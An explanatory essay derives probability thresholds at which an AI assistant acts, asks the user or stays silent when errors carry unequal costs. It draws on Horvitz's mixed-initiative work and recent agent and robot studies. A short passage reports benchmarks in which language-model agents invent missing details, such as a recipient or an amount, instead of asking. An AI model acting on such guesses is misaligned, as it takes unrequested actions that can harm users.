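# When an AI assistant should act, ask or stay silent: setting expected-utility thresholds when errors have unequal costs

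## The choice between acting, asking and staying silent

An AI assistant that can act on its user's behalf often has to choose what to do before the user has asked for anything. Suppose the assistant has access to the user's email and calendar, and the user opens a message from a colleague: "Could we go over the budget on Thursday at three?" The assistant can book the meeting and send the colleague an invitation, ask the user whether to book it, or do nothing for now. It can't tell from the message alone which is best. The user may be glad to have the meeting booked, but she may also be about to decline, or may have agreed on another time by phone.

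The assistant can act, ask or stay silent, and the user either wants the action or does not. Three of the six possible outcomes are failures. In a *wrong action*, the assistant books a meeting the user did not want. In a *needless question*, it asks whether to book a meeting she did not want. In *missed help*, it stays silent when she wanted the meeting booked. *Silence* means that the assistant takes no visible step now, but it can still step in later.

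The failures differ in severity. After a wrong booking, the user has to withdraw an invitation and explain herself to a colleague. A needless question takes a glance and a click, and may break her concentration. If the assistant stays silent when she wanted help, she books the meeting by hand, as she would have without an assistant. Suppose that, compared with silence, a wanted booking saves her 5 minutes (B), an unwanted one wastes 10 (H), and being asked takes 1 (q). These figures are invented, but their proportions seem reasonable for a routine meeting.

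| Option | She wants the meeting booked | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Book it | +5 | −10 (wrong action) |
| Ask first, then follow her answer | +4 | −1 (needless question) |
| Stay silent | 0 (missed help) | 0 |

Missed help scores 0 rather than −5 because all scores are measured in minutes relative to silence. The user loses the 5 minutes that a booking would have saved.

### Expected utility, goal probability and calibration

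The assistant has to choose without knowing whether the user wants the action it is considering. It can estimate the probability that the user does, given what it has observed. This is the *goal probability*, written p. For example, p might be 0.8 if a message names a day and an hour and comes from a colleague whose invitations the user usually accepts.

The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. At p = 0.8, booking the meeting is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes. Asking is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 minutes, and silence is worth 0. So the assistant should ask, even though the user probably wants the meeting.

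The ranking changes with p. At 0.95, booking is worth 4.25 minutes on average and asking 3.75, so asking is no longer worth the interruption. At 0.1, booking loses 8.5 minutes on average and asking loses half a minute, so staying silent is best.

All of this depends on the assistant's probabilities being *calibrated*, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of a hundred messages to which the assistant gives a probability of 0.95, the user should turn out to want a meeting in about 95. If she wants one in only 60, the assistant will keep booking meetings at an average loss of one minute each, when asking would have gained her an average of 2 minutes.

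### The dispute over interface agents

In the 1990s, researchers in human–computer interaction disagreed about whether software should make such choices at all. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab built *interface agents*, programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended *direct manipulation*, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and make quick, small, reversible changes whose results they see at once. The two debated at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

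Maes argued for software agents because users were overloaded. She said that computers now connected people to a constantly changing network, that most new users had no training, and that people with more tasks than they can handle delegate some of them. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let a user send an agent to sell a second-hand CD with an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a time limit of two months. Shneiderman preferred tools that left every step to the user. His FilmFinder plotted about 1,500 films as points on a screen, and people narrowed them down with sliders.

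Shneiderman's objections apply to both the probability and the costs in the calculation above, although he did not put them that way. In the written positions for the second debate, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), he doubted that a computer could easily determine a user's intentions, which is a doubt about p. He also held that people can take responsibility only for systems they can predict and control, which makes an unexpected action costly even when it does little other damage.

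A member of the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits, where mistakes are serious. Shneiderman replied that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off. Maes replied that she had chosen problems where an error does little harm, such as suggesting a web page that the user does not care about. Shneiderman and Maes record her view that much of their disagreement came from working on different kinds of problem. The arithmetic supports this view, since an agent can act on a weak guess when H is close to zero but needs to be much more confident when H is large.

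Agents of this period already had thresholds. *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998) describes how the MIT agents worked. For each new situation, such as an incoming email, the agent looked up the most similar past situations, picked the action the user had taken in them and computed a confidence value. It compared this value with two thresholds set by the user. If the confidence reached the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted and added the action to a list for the user to inspect. If it reached only the lower "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Below that, the agent consulted other agents and did nothing if they could not help either.

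Fleming and Cohen added a third threshold, the "bother" threshold, for asking questions. In their example, David Fleming sends a message with the subject "Hockey pool" to a user who files David's messages in one folder and hockey messages in another. The two filing actions score almost the same (2.272 against 2.201), and the MIT mail agent would probably have done nothing. Fleming and Cohen's agent computed a "clarification factor", which took into account how close the scores were, how important the actions were and how often the agent had recently interrupted the user. If the factor exceeded the bother threshold, the agent opened a dialogue. Neither design included a reason for setting a threshold at one value rather than another.

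### Horvitz's answer

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining automation with direct manipulation rather than choosing between them. The interface would be "mixed-initiative" because either the user or the system could take the next step. The system should act on its own only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting. From the values of the outcomes, Horvitz derived one threshold probability for choosing between action and inaction, and two for when the system can also ask. He pointed out that a threshold set by hand implies some view of what the outcomes are worth. The users of the MIT agents had therefore been judging how bad different errors were, without stating those judgments.

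Four of the paper's twelve principles bear on the choice between acting, asking and staying silent. A system should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals by working with probabilities instead of settling on a single guess. It should weigh the benefits and harms of each action, which vary with the situation. For example, an unwanted window disrupts the user more when they are deep in other work. The system should use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, while taking into account that it may bother the user needlessly. And designers should limit the harm done by poor guesses, for instance by letting an offer expire or letting the user dismiss it easily.

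The first three of these concern choosing well when the losses from errors are fixed, whereas the fourth, easy recovery, reduces those losses. If the user could undo an unwanted booking before the invitation went out, and so lose 2 minutes instead of 10, then at p = 0.8 booking would have an expected value of 3.6 minutes, more than asking. Adding an undo button can therefore sometimes help a designer more than improving the estimate of p.

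Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability and on the expected costs and benefits, it waited, asked her about her intentions, or went ahead. When it went ahead, it worked out the date and time that the message implied, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could then correct and save. It took "tomorrow" in a message written yesterday to mean today. If it could not determine a time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing.

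In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked aloud whether to make the appointment. If the user answered "sure" or "do it", the character made it; if she answered "nah" or "go away", it nodded and disappeared. If she said nothing, it waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. She could also click an icon on the screen to start the service herself when LookOut had failed to offer it. Microsoft showed the system in a national television commercial in 1998. Its page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes the commercial as an expression of Horvitz's hopes for where such services might go.

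LookOut shows that a working program can use this reasoning, but not that users were better off with it. Horvitz reports how long several users read a message before they were ready for an offer of help, but he reports no comparison of people working with and without the system. Shneiderman had ended his side of the 1997 debate by asking for such tests, with real users doing real tasks.

### Why the question has returned

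The most LookOut ordinarily did was fill in a form that the user could close. Assistants built on large language models can also send a reply, buy a ticket or delete a thread if developers connect them to other software. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, distinguishes assisting, which means giving information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject, from acting, which means using tools, committing resources or changing something in the outside world. By this definition, most of what LookOut did was assistance, or, in terms of the table above, action with a small H. The survey lists false alarms and irreversible actions among the risks of letting a system initiate help. The principle of making errors easy to undo is of little use for irreversible actions.

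*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that designers of software for exploring data visually had adopted only a narrow subset of Horvitz's principles. According to the review, more of the principles are likely to become relevant as people hand over more control, because bad decisions by the software could then have serious consequences and damage users' trust.

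Some tests also suggest that language models, by default, ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several of them. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents given requests with missing or ambiguous details tended to invent the missing details instead of asking for them. In ClarifyMT-Bench, ten models asked for clarification too rarely, and the tendency grew worse as conversations went on. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026), which revisits Horvitz's principles for chat interfaces, cites a finding that models often commit to an assumption early in a conversation and then fail to recover from it. These tests mostly concern incomplete requests from users, so they differ somewhat from the case of the colleague's email. But a model that guesses a missing argument is still acting where it should have asked, and a wrong guess can do serious harm if the argument is a recipient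 or an amount of money.

Recent work again takes into account the burden a question places on the user. *Value of Information* (2026) has a language model estimate how much an answer would improve its later choice, and ask only if the improvement justifies the user's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) deals with several agents that compete for one person's limited attention when they ask questions.

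Two problems have to be solved before an assistant can use this. The first is finding the thresholds where the best option changes. With the figures above, silence is best at 0.1, asking at 0.8 and booking at 0.95, so one threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.8 and another between 0.8 and 0.95. The assistant needs to know where in those ranges they lie, and how far they move when a gain or a cost changes.

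The other problem is that people may not weigh a lost minute and a saved one equally. A user's *failure weight*, w, is the factor by which she counts a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If w is 3, the booking at p = 0.8 is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2, so she would prefer the assistant to stay silent rather than act. An assistant that assumed a w of 1 would score the same booking at +2. It is less clear whether the assistant should ask her more often or stay silent more often, because being asked is also a loss, and she weighs it more heavily too.

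## Computing the two thresholds from the value of each outcome

For the routine meeting in the table above, silence is best when the goal probability is below 0.2, booking is best above 0.9, and asking is best in between. If the colleague's message were instead about a larger meeting, with several people to invite and a room to reserve, the user would need longer to set it up by hand and longer to cancel it if she did not want it. A wanted booking would then save her 10 minutes (B) instead of 5, an unwanted one would lose her 20 (H) instead of 10, and a question would still lose her 1 (q). These figures, which the remaining examples also use, move the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.95, as derived below.

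### Acting or staying silent

Horvitz begins with a system that can only act or do nothing, which leaves four possible outcomes, and he gives each of them a value. Let a₁ be the value of acting when she wants the action and a₀ the value of acting when she does not. Let s₁ and s₀ be the values of silence in the same two cases. Then:

- acting is worth p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀
- silence is worth p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

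Plotted against p, both expressions are straight lines. The line for acting runs from a₀ at p = 0, where she certainly does not want the action, to a₁ at p = 1, where she certainly does. The line for silence runs from s₀ to s₁. At any p, the better option is the one whose line is higher. The line for acting starts below the line for silence, because a wrong action is worse than none, and ends above it, so the two cross exactly once.

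At the crossing, the two expressions are equal. Rearranging them gives:

p × (a₁ − s₁) = (1 − p) × (s₀ − a₀)

The left side is the expected gain from acting rather than staying silent, and the right side is the expected loss. Solving for p gives the threshold, which Horvitz calls p*:

p* = (s₀ − a₀) / [(s₀ − a₀) + (a₁ − s₁)]

If silence is the zero point, s₁ and s₀ are both 0, a₁ is B and a₀ is −H. The act–silence threshold is then H/(B + H), which is 20/30 or 0.667 for the larger meeting. Equivalently, the assistant should act only if the odds that she wants the booking are better than H to B, here 2 to 1. The routine meeting has half the gain and half the harm, but its act–silence threshold is the same because the threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B.

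Machine learning uses the same ratio in cost-sensitive classification, the problem of sorting cases into classes when some mistakes do more harm than others. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the best threshold for two classes. If correct decisions carry no loss, the threshold is the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative. A wrong action is a false positive and missed help is a false negative, so this is also H/(B + H). Elkan points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Standard classifiers in effect use a threshold of 0.5, which would suit an assistant only if a wrong action did exactly as much harm as a wanted action did good.

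Doctors face the same choice when a patient may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* presents Pauker and Kassirer's model, which uses the same two expected-utility equations, with treatment in place of action and disease in place of the user's goal. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) proves the cost-ratio formula in a few lines and describes it as a standard result of Bayesian decision theory. Because the formula is well established, any dispute about an assistant's threshold is likely to be about the numbers that go into it.

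The values of all the outcomes have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a published dataset on bank loans. Its cost table charges the bank 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. This error distorts the bank's totals but happens to leave its individual decisions unchanged. A similar error in the meeting example would change decisions. A designer might credit a wanted booking with the 10 minutes it saves and also count 10 lost minutes against staying silent when the user wanted the booking. This would count the same 10 minutes twice and lower the threshold from 0.667 to 20/40, or 0.5. At p = 0.6 the assistant would then book the meeting, at an average loss of 2 minutes.

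### Adding the question

The option to ask adds a third line. Suppose that the user always answers truthfully and the assistant does what she says. (The calculation is more complicated if her answers can be wrong or she can undo the action.) If she wants the booking, asking gives her the full gain minus the loss from being asked. If she doesn't want it, she has only that loss.

| Option | She wants the booking | She does not | Expected value in minutes |
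|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | B − q = 9 | −q = −1 | pB − q = 10p − 1 |
| Act | B = 10 | −H = −20 | pB − (1 − p)H = 30p − 20 |

Silence and asking are equally good where pB − q = 0, which gives p = q/B. Asking and acting are equally good where pB − q = pB − (1 − p)H. Cancelling pB leaves q = (1 − p)H, so p = 1 − q/H. These are the simplest forms of the two thresholds in Horvitz's graph once he adds dialogue as an option. Both weight a lost minute the same as a saved one, so the failure weight is 1.

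| Threshold | Formula | Larger meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Silence–ask | q/B | 0.10 |
| Ask–act | 1 − q/H | 0.95 |
| Act–silence, if asking is impossible | H/(B + H) | 0.667 |

Three messages with different goal probabilities show the rule at work:

| Goal probability | Silence | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | −18.5 | Silence |
| 0.5 | 0 | +4 | −5 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0 | +8.7 | +9.1 | Act |

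When p is 0.97, acting is better than asking by only 0.4 minutes. The margin can never exceed q, because even when the assistant is certain, acting saves the user only the minute that the question takes. Asking when silence would have been best also loses her at most a minute on average. But acting when p is 0.5, when the assistant should have asked, loses her 9 minutes on average. So if the assistant is unsure of its estimate of p, and questions take little time, it does less damage by asking too often than by acting too often, at least until there are too many questions.

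The option of asking makes the assistant less likely to act and less likely to stay silent. Without it, the assistant would book the meeting whenever p is above 0.667 and stay silent otherwise. With it, the assistant books only above 0.95, stays silent only below 0.10, and asks in between. At p = 0.8, for instance, booking is worth 4 minutes and asking is worth 7. Similarly, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split the single treatment threshold into two when the doctor can order a test, one between doing nothing and testing and one between testing and treating. Their test can give a wrong result, so their thresholds also depend on its accuracy.

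The silence–ask threshold does not depend on H, because neither silence nor a truthfully answered question leads to a wrong action. The ask–act threshold does not depend on B, because a user who wants the booking gets it whether the assistant asks or acts. If a wrong booking lost the user 200 minutes instead of 20, H would be ten times larger, and the ask–act threshold would rise to 0.995 while the silence–ask threshold stayed at 0.10. The assistant would then ask in cases where it had previously acted, but it would not stay silent more often.

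*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) found the same pattern for robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Its thresholds come from Yao's three-way decision theory, in which a decision-maker accepts, rejects or defers. Yao's formulas calculate the thresholds from the losses for each choice, and with the figures for the larger meeting they also give 0.95 and 0.10. Under Derner's rule, a larger loss from executing an unsafe instruction makes the robot ask more often but does not change how often it refuses.

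An assistant can compute the two thresholds once and then compare p with them for each message, instead of working out expected utilities every time. LookOut came with default values for the outcomes and recomputed the thresholds if a user changed them. Users could also set the two thresholds directly.

Anyone who sets thresholds directly can use the formulas in reverse to find the values those thresholds imply. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9 mean that q is a fifth of B and a tenth of H. If a question takes 1 minute of the user's time, she is treating a wanted booking as worth 5 minutes and a wrong one as a loss of 10 minutes. If those figures look absurd to her, she has set the thresholds wrongly.

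### When asking is never best

As questions become more expensive, the two thresholds move towards each other and the range in which the assistant should ask shrinks.

| Cost of a question (q) | Silence–ask | Ask–act | Asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.10 | 0.95 | between 0.10 and 0.95 |
| 2 minutes | 0.20 | 0.90 | between 0.20 and 0.90 |
| 4 minutes | 0.40 | 0.80 | between 0.40 and 0.80 |
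| 6 minutes | 0.60 | 0.70 | between 0.60 and 0.70 |
| 6.67 minutes or more | none | none | never |

The thresholds meet where q/B = 1 − q/H. Solving for q gives BH/(B + H), which is 200/30, or about 6.67 minutes. If q is at least that large, the assistant should never ask and should use the act–silence threshold instead.

The limit is the most that an answer can be worth. At p = 0.667, acting and silence are both worth 0. If the assistant could get a truthful answer without taking any of the user's time, it would book the meeting two times in three and gain 10 minutes each time, an average of 6.67. An answer is worth less at a lower p, where silence is more likely to be right anyway, and at a higher p, where acting is more likely to be right anyway. Asking is therefore never worthwhile if it takes more than 6.67 minutes of the user's time.

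The limit BH/(B + H) is always smaller than both B and H, so if wrong actions do little harm, only very quick questions are worth asking. Suppose that in the sort of problem Maes chose, such as suggesting a web page, a good suggestion gains the user 10 minutes and a bad one loses her 1. The limit is then 0.91 minutes, so a one-minute question is never worth asking. The assistant should make the suggestion without asking whenever p is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

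*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) covers a case in which staying silent is not an option. A simulated robot has failed at a task and must either carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong repair costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. If the person always answered correctly, the robot should act whenever the probability that its diagnosis is right exceeds 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The simulated person gives the right cause only 80% of the time, which makes asking less valuable and lowers the threshold to 0.59.

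When Pathak and Krishna raised the cost of a question from 1 to 3 to 6 units, the threshold fell from 0.82 to 0.59 to 0.24. At 10 units, the robot should never ask. The robot cannot choose to do nothing, so there is no lower threshold. At a question cost of 3, for example, it should ask even if its diagnosis is almost certainly wrong.

### How circumstances move the lines

B, H and q change with the user's situation, and each change moves at least one end of a line. Horvitz gives three examples. H rises if the user is deep in other work. H falls if she has a large screen, because a needless calendar window is less likely to cover what she is looking at. B, which is measured against silence, rises if she is in a hurry, because going without help she wanted is then worse for her.

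The figures below show how far such changes could move the thresholds. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Situation | B | H | q | Silence–ask | Ask–act | Act–silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger meeting, as before | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.667 |
| Deep in other work, wrong actions cost more | 10 | 40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.975 | 0.80 |
| Deep in other work, questions cost more too | 10 | 40 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
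| Large screen | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| In a hurry | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Of the two rows for a user deep in other work, one assumes that only wrong actions become worse, so the assistant should act less readily and ask instead. The other also counts the disturbance a question causes someone who is concentrating. If q rises from 1 to 4 while H only doubles, the assistant should stay silent much more often, but it should also act without asking at a slightly lower probability (0.90 instead of 0.95). The ask–act threshold depends on the ratio of q to H, so it would not move if concentration made questions and wrong actions worse in the same proportion.

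The row for the hurried user assumes that she still loses a minute when asked a question. A person in a hurry may also mind the question more, and then the silence–ask threshold could stay where it was or even rise. A designer therefore has to consider everything that a change of circumstances affects, because knowing that the user is busy is not enough to tell which way a threshold should move.

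A program that stores B, H and q as numbers can easily recompute the thresholds. Language models do not reliably make the same adjustment when a prompt only states the costs. Pathak and Krishna gave open vision-language models (models that take both images and text) the robot's choice and its costs. The models did not change how often they asked when the cost of a question changed fourfold.

Derner tested three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step, to compare a rule that computes the best action from a table of costs with a prompt that gives the model the same table and asks for the lowest-cost action. On household instructions, the computed rule lost an average of 0.28 units per instruction, while the prompt with the costs, a plain prompt and an agent without safeguards lost between 0.57 and 0.83. In two new robot settings, the rule was significantly better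 in only half of the comparisons, but it was never significantly worse.

The rule's advantage may come partly from better probability estimates rather than better use of the costs, because Derner fitted its probabilities on 432 labelled household instructions, while the prompted models saw no labelled examples. The result may also depend on the model, since Derner cites earlier work in which stating the cost ratio moved decisions towards the best rule mainly for reasoning models.

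### More than three options

An assistant often has more than three options. It can also suggest a time, leave a draft for the user to check or make a provisional booking. Tang and colleagues extend Horvitz's result to any finite set of options. Write uᵢ for the value of option i when p is 0, and dᵢ for the amount by which its value changes as p goes from 0 to 1. Its expected utility is then uᵢ + p × dᵢ, again a straight line. The best value available at each p follows the *upper envelope*, the outline made by whichever line is highest at that point. Two options i and j with different slopes are equally good at:

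pᵢⱼ = (uᵢ − uⱼ) / (dⱼ − dᵢ)

For asking and acting in the meeting example, the lines cross at (−1 + 20)/(30 − 10), or 0.95, as before. A crossing counts as a threshold only if it lies between 0 and 1 and no other line is higher there. The act–silence crossing at 0.667 is not a threshold when the assistant can ask a question that takes a minute of the user's time, because the line for asking is well above it.

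Tang and colleagues' Proposition 1 also gives a condition under which the thresholds come in a sensible order. If the options are arranged from least to most intrusive or risky and their slopes never decrease along that order, the preference between any two options can switch at most once as p rises, a property known as *single crossing*. The best option then only moves up the order. The meeting example meets the condition because silence, asking and acting have slopes of 0, 10 and 30.

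Suppose the assistant can also leave a finished invitation in the user's drafts folder. If she wants the meeting, she spends half a minute checking and sending the draft, so she gains 9.5 minutes. If she doesn't, she spends 2 minutes working out what the draft is and deleting it. The expected gain from drafting is therefore 11.5p − 2 minutes. Silence is still best up to p = 0.10, but asking is now best only from there to 0.667. Between 0.667 and 0.973 the assistant should leave a draft, and above 0.973 it should send the invitation itself. If the draft gained her only 8 minutes, drafting would be worth one minute less than asking at every value of p, so the assistant should never choose it.

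Tang and colleagues require the designer to check the slopes of the expected-utility lines rather than assume that asking, assisting and acting form a scale. They also treat permission separately from cost. If the user has not authorised an action, the assistant must leave it out of the comparison, however high its expected utility.

Their proposition assumes that only p varies, and they warn that a fixed threshold on the probability of a need may be wrong if the content or the risk of the action also varies. Suppose the assistant is 97% sure that the user wants to meet her colleague but, if she does, only 70% sure that it has the right time. The probability that she wants this particular booking is 0.97 × 0.7, or about 0.68. Booking is then worth about 0.4 minutes on average, and asking her to confirm the proposed time is worth about 5.8 minutes. Asking is therefore better, but an assistant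 that compared 0.97 with the ask–act threshold would send the invitation.

*PRISM* (2026) derives a threshold for assistants that offer help unprompted. It distinguishes the probability that the user needs help, n, from the probability that she would accept it. The assistant should offer help if the probability of acceptance is at least C/(C + nM), where C is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missed help. With C = 20 and M = 10, the required probability of acceptance is 0.667 if the user is certain to need help (n = 1) and 0.8 if n = 0.5.

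In Derner's cost table, executing an ambiguous instruction costs 5 units, executing one the robot can't carry out costs 3, and executing an unsafe one costs 20. Asking about a clear instruction costs 1. If the only doubt is whether the robot can do the task, it should act when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 2/3. The threshold rises to 5/6 if the only doubt is whether the instruction is ambiguous, and to 18/19, or about 0.95, if the only doubt is whether it is unsafe. A robot that is 90% sure an instruction is clear should carry it out if the other 10% is the chance that it is ambiguous, but ask if the other 10% is the chance that it is unsafe. When several of these doubts apply, the robot should act only if the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds a weighted sum of the other probabilities, in which the unsafe possibility has a weight of 18.

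The stakes can also differ from one case to the next, even when the action is the same. In an example of Elkan's, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount when it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. An assistant that can buy tickets or pay invoices has the same problem, so it should calculate H from the amount each time.

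*Value of Information* criticises existing assistants for either using confidence thresholds that someone has to tune for each task or ignoring differences in what is at stake. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, its method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 utility points in high-cost settings.

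## How a heavier weight on failures moves each threshold

The thresholds for the larger meeting, 0.10 for asking and 0.95 for acting, are based on a failure weight (w) of 1. Suppose the user counts lost minutes five times as heavily as gained ones, so that w is 5. This invented figure is larger than the weights given below for investors, but it makes the changes in the thresholds easy to see.

Whether the assistant should then ask more often or stay silent more often depends on which failures carry the weight. Horvitz's model gives each of the six outcomes its own value, so a designer can weight some failures and leave others alone. With B = 10, H = 20 and q = 1, the values in minutes are:

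| Failures that carry the weight | Act, wanted | Act, unwanted | Ask, wanted | Ask, unwanted | Silence, wanted | Silence, unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | −20 | +9 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong actions | +10 | −100 | +9 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong actions and needless questions | +10 | −100 | +9 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong actions, needless questions and missed help | +5 | −100 | +4 | −5 | −25 | 0 |

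### Wrong actions only

If the user minds only wrong actions, wH replaces H in the formulas from the previous section. The act–silence threshold becomes wH/(B + wH), which is 100/110 or 0.909. The ask–act threshold becomes 1 − q/(wH), which is 1 − 1/100 or 0.99. The silence–ask threshold stays at 0.10 because it does not depend on H.

Like a larger H, a heavier weight on failures makes the assistant ask in some cases where it used to act. For example, at a goal probability of 0.97, it would have booked the meeting before. Booking is now worth 9.7 − 3 = 6.7 weighted minutes and asking is worth 8.7, so it should ask. The assistant stays silent more often only if it cannot ask. It then stays silent on every message with a goal probability between 0.667 and 0.909, which it would have acted on before.

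When Derner raised the loss from executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 units, the threshold for an instruction that may be unsafe rose from 18/19 to 98/99, or about 0.99. The robot still refused only when the probability that the instruction was unsafe exceeded 0.6.

### Needless questions as well

A user who resents an unwanted booking may also resent a pointless question. If needless questions carry the weight too, being asked about a meeting she does not want counts as 5 minutes. Being asked about a meeting she does want still counts as 1, since the question leads to a booking she is glad to have. Asking is now better than silence when:

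p × (B − q) > (1 − p) × wq

The silence–ask threshold is therefore wq/(B − q + wq), which is 5/14, or about 0.357. At p = 0.3, asking used to be worth 2 minutes. It is now worth 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.8 minutes, so the assistant should stay silent.

The ask–act threshold hardly changes from the version with weighted wrong actions. Acting instead of asking saves q if she wants the booking and loses an extra w(H − q) if she does not. The threshold is therefore w(H − q)/[w(H − q) + q], or 95/96, which also rounds to 0.99.

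Every loss when she does not want the booking is now five times as large, so the odds at every threshold are five times as high. The threshold rises from 1:9 to 5:9 for asking, from 19:1 to 95:1 for acting, and from 2:1 to 10:1 for acting when the assistant cannot ask. The assistant could get the same behaviour by keeping its old thresholds and dividing the odds that she wants the booking by 5. A goal probability of 0.8 (odds of 4:1) would then count as a probability of 0.444 (odds of 4:5).

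Some users mind every question, including the useful ones. Each question then counts as wq = 5 minutes whatever the answer. The silence–ask threshold is wq/B, or 0.50, and the ask–act threshold is 1 − wq/(wH), which stays at 0.95 because w cancels. If the weight rises to 9.5, the two thresholds meet at 0.95, and above that weight the assistant should never ask. If only needless questions carry the weight, both thresholds rise together, so there is always some range in which asking is best.

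### Missed help as well

Missed help is a loss only if the user expected it. A user who planned to book a meeting herself loses nothing when the assistant stays silent, but one who has come to rely on the assistant is unpleasantly surprised to find the meeting unbooked.

Suppose her expectation lies halfway between a wanted booking and missed help. The booking then leaves her 5 minutes better off than she expected, and missed help leaves her 5 minutes worse off. The difference is still the 10 minutes of B, so nothing is counted twice and the thresholds at w = 1 do not change. But at w = 5, the 5 lost minutes count as 25.

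When she wants the booking, acting is now better than silence by 5 + 25 = 30, and the act–silence threshold is 100/(100 + 30), or 0.769. Write G for the part of B that she experiences as a gain and L for the part whose absence she experiences as a loss. The threshold is then:

wH / (wH + G + wL)

As w grows, G matters less, and the threshold approaches H/(H + L), which is 20/25 or 0.8. The threshold never exceeds 0.8, because a heavier weight increases the penalty for wrongly staying silent as well as the penalty for wrongly acting.

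The silence–ask threshold also falls most of the way back, to 5/34, or 0.147. Asking is better than silence by 4 + 25 = 29 when she wants the booking and worse by 5 when she does not. The ask–act threshold stays at 95/96 because it does not depend on B.

If she regards a finished booking as normal, she counts all 10 minutes of missed help as a loss, along with the minute that any question takes. Every value in the calculation is then zero or a loss, so multiplying the losses by five leaves every threshold where it was at w = 1. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives language models simple choices between acting and holding back, and the same cancellation occurs there because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. To set the threshold, a designer therefore needs to know which mistakes a user hates more, not just that she hates mistakes.

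| Failures that carry the weight (w = 5) | Silence–ask | Ask–act | Act–silence, if asking is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.667 |
| Wrong actions | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.909 |
| Wrong actions and needless questions | 0.357 | 0.99 | 0.909 |
| Wrong actions and every question | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.909 |
| Wrong actions, needless questions and half of B as missed help | 0.147 | 0.99 | 0.769 |
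| Every outcome, with a finished booking as the norm | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.667 |

### When the user's answer can be wrong

So far, a heavier weight on wrong actions has never made the assistant stay silent more often when it could ask. That result depends on the user answering correctly. Suppose the user misreads the question or clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. Asking about an unwanted meeting then leads to a wrong booking in one case out of 20, so asking carries some of the risk of acting.

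In that case, a question about a wanted meeting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 minutes. A question about an unwanted one loses 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 minutes at w = 1 and 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 minutes at w = 5. The silence–ask threshold therefore rises from 0.19 at w = 1 to 0.41 at w = 5, although only wrong actions carry the weight. At p = 0.8, asking is better than silence until w reaches 33. Beyond that, a "yes" from the user is not reliable enough to make asking worthwhile.

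In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that act on stored information. They prove that as the harm from an error grows, the best choice can move from going ahead to checking, and then from checking to declining without a check. In their example, an agent with a 60-day-old delivery address should send routine documents there without checking but confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The move to declining occurs because a fallible check leaves some risk even when it confirms the address. If the check is perfect and not too burdensome, checking remains best however great the harm.

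Refusals stayed constant in Derner's results because Derner raised the loss from executing an unsafe instruction but kept the loss from asking about one at 2. According to Derner, that 2 matches a loss of 1 for the question plus a one-in-20 chance that the robot later executes the instruction, at a loss of 20. If the loss from execution rises to 100, the same reasoning puts the loss from asking at 1 + 100/20 = 6. The robot should then refuse once the probability that the instruction is unsafe exceeds one third, instead of 0.6.

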